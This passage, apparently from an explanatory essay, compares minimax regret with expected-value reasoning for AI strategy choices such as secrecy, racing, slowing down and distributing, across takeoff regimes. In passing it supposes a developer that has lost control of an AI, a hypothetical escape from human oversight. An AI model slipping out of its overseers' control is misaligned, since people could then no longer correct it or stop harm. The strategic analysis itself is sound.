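Secrecy is easy to reverse in principle, because a company can publish next year what it hid this year, whereas it can't make something secret again after distributing it. But by then rivals may have started their own programmes in response, and they have reason to wonder what else the company is hiding. Racing can have similar lasting effects. If a leader ends its own crash programme, the ones it provoked may continue, and if it has already lost control of an AI, it is too late to slow down.

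### When regret is a poor guide

Maximum regret ignores how likely each regime is. Someone who gives all four regimes equal probability would choose to slow down, which has an average score of 60. But someone who is 80% sure that takeoff will be slow and defence will gain more should distribute instead, even though distribution has a maximum regret of 55. Distributing becomes the better choice above about 72%, if the other three regimes are equally likely.

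Many decision theorists think people should always use probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that anyone who obeys a set of reasonable-looking axioms must act as though maximising expected value. It also finds that regret rankings very often depend on which options are on the list, which is Chernoff's old objection. Here, if governments could somehow rule out distribution, slowing down would become the best strategy in the slow, defensible regime, and secrecy's largest regret would drop from 35 to 20, moving it from third place to a tie for first.

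Manski recommends using regret when people find no set of probabilities credible. This is often the case in arguments about AI, where informed people disagree about whether takeoff will last months or decades. Anyone who does trust their probabilities should use them with the scores in the table to calculate expected payoffs.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether a related rule, which favours options that do well enough across many scenarios, seems sensible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. The same question applies to regret. A table with four regimes leaves out a takeoff lasting minutes, presumably because its author finds it too unlikely, and that is already a judgment about probability.

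Leaving a regime off the list can do more damage than scoring one wrongly. Manski calls the listed states the "known unknowns" and says that decision theory doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose the table had a fifth regime, in which the leader wins if it goes at full speed, loses if it slows down at all, and faces a hostile rival that will race whatever happens. If racing scores 60 there and slowing down scores 15, the maximum regret from slowing down rises from 20 to 45. Racing then has the smallest maximum regret, at 30. Supporters of racing think the fifth regime describes the real world, so a table without it is biased against them.

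An incomplete list of regimes also weakens the other methods, since assigning probabilities to four regimes still leaves out the fifth. A table of regrets at least makes the omission easy to challenge, because a critic can add the missing regime, score all six strategies in it and see whether the ranking changes. But that doesn't help with a regime nobody has imagined, which is a reason to be especially wary of mistakes that can't be undone.

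Low regret also doesn't make a strategy safe. Gan's paper on allocating computing power picks a rule by its largest regret across 13 possibilities for how safety research works. With the smallest budget tested, the chosen rule is never more than 5.9 percentage points worse than the best comparable rule for someone who knew which possibility was true. Yet in one of the 13 cases, where the danger continues after takeoff ends, the chance of catastrophe under that rule is over 99%. The regret is small there because no rule in the comparison does much better within that budget.
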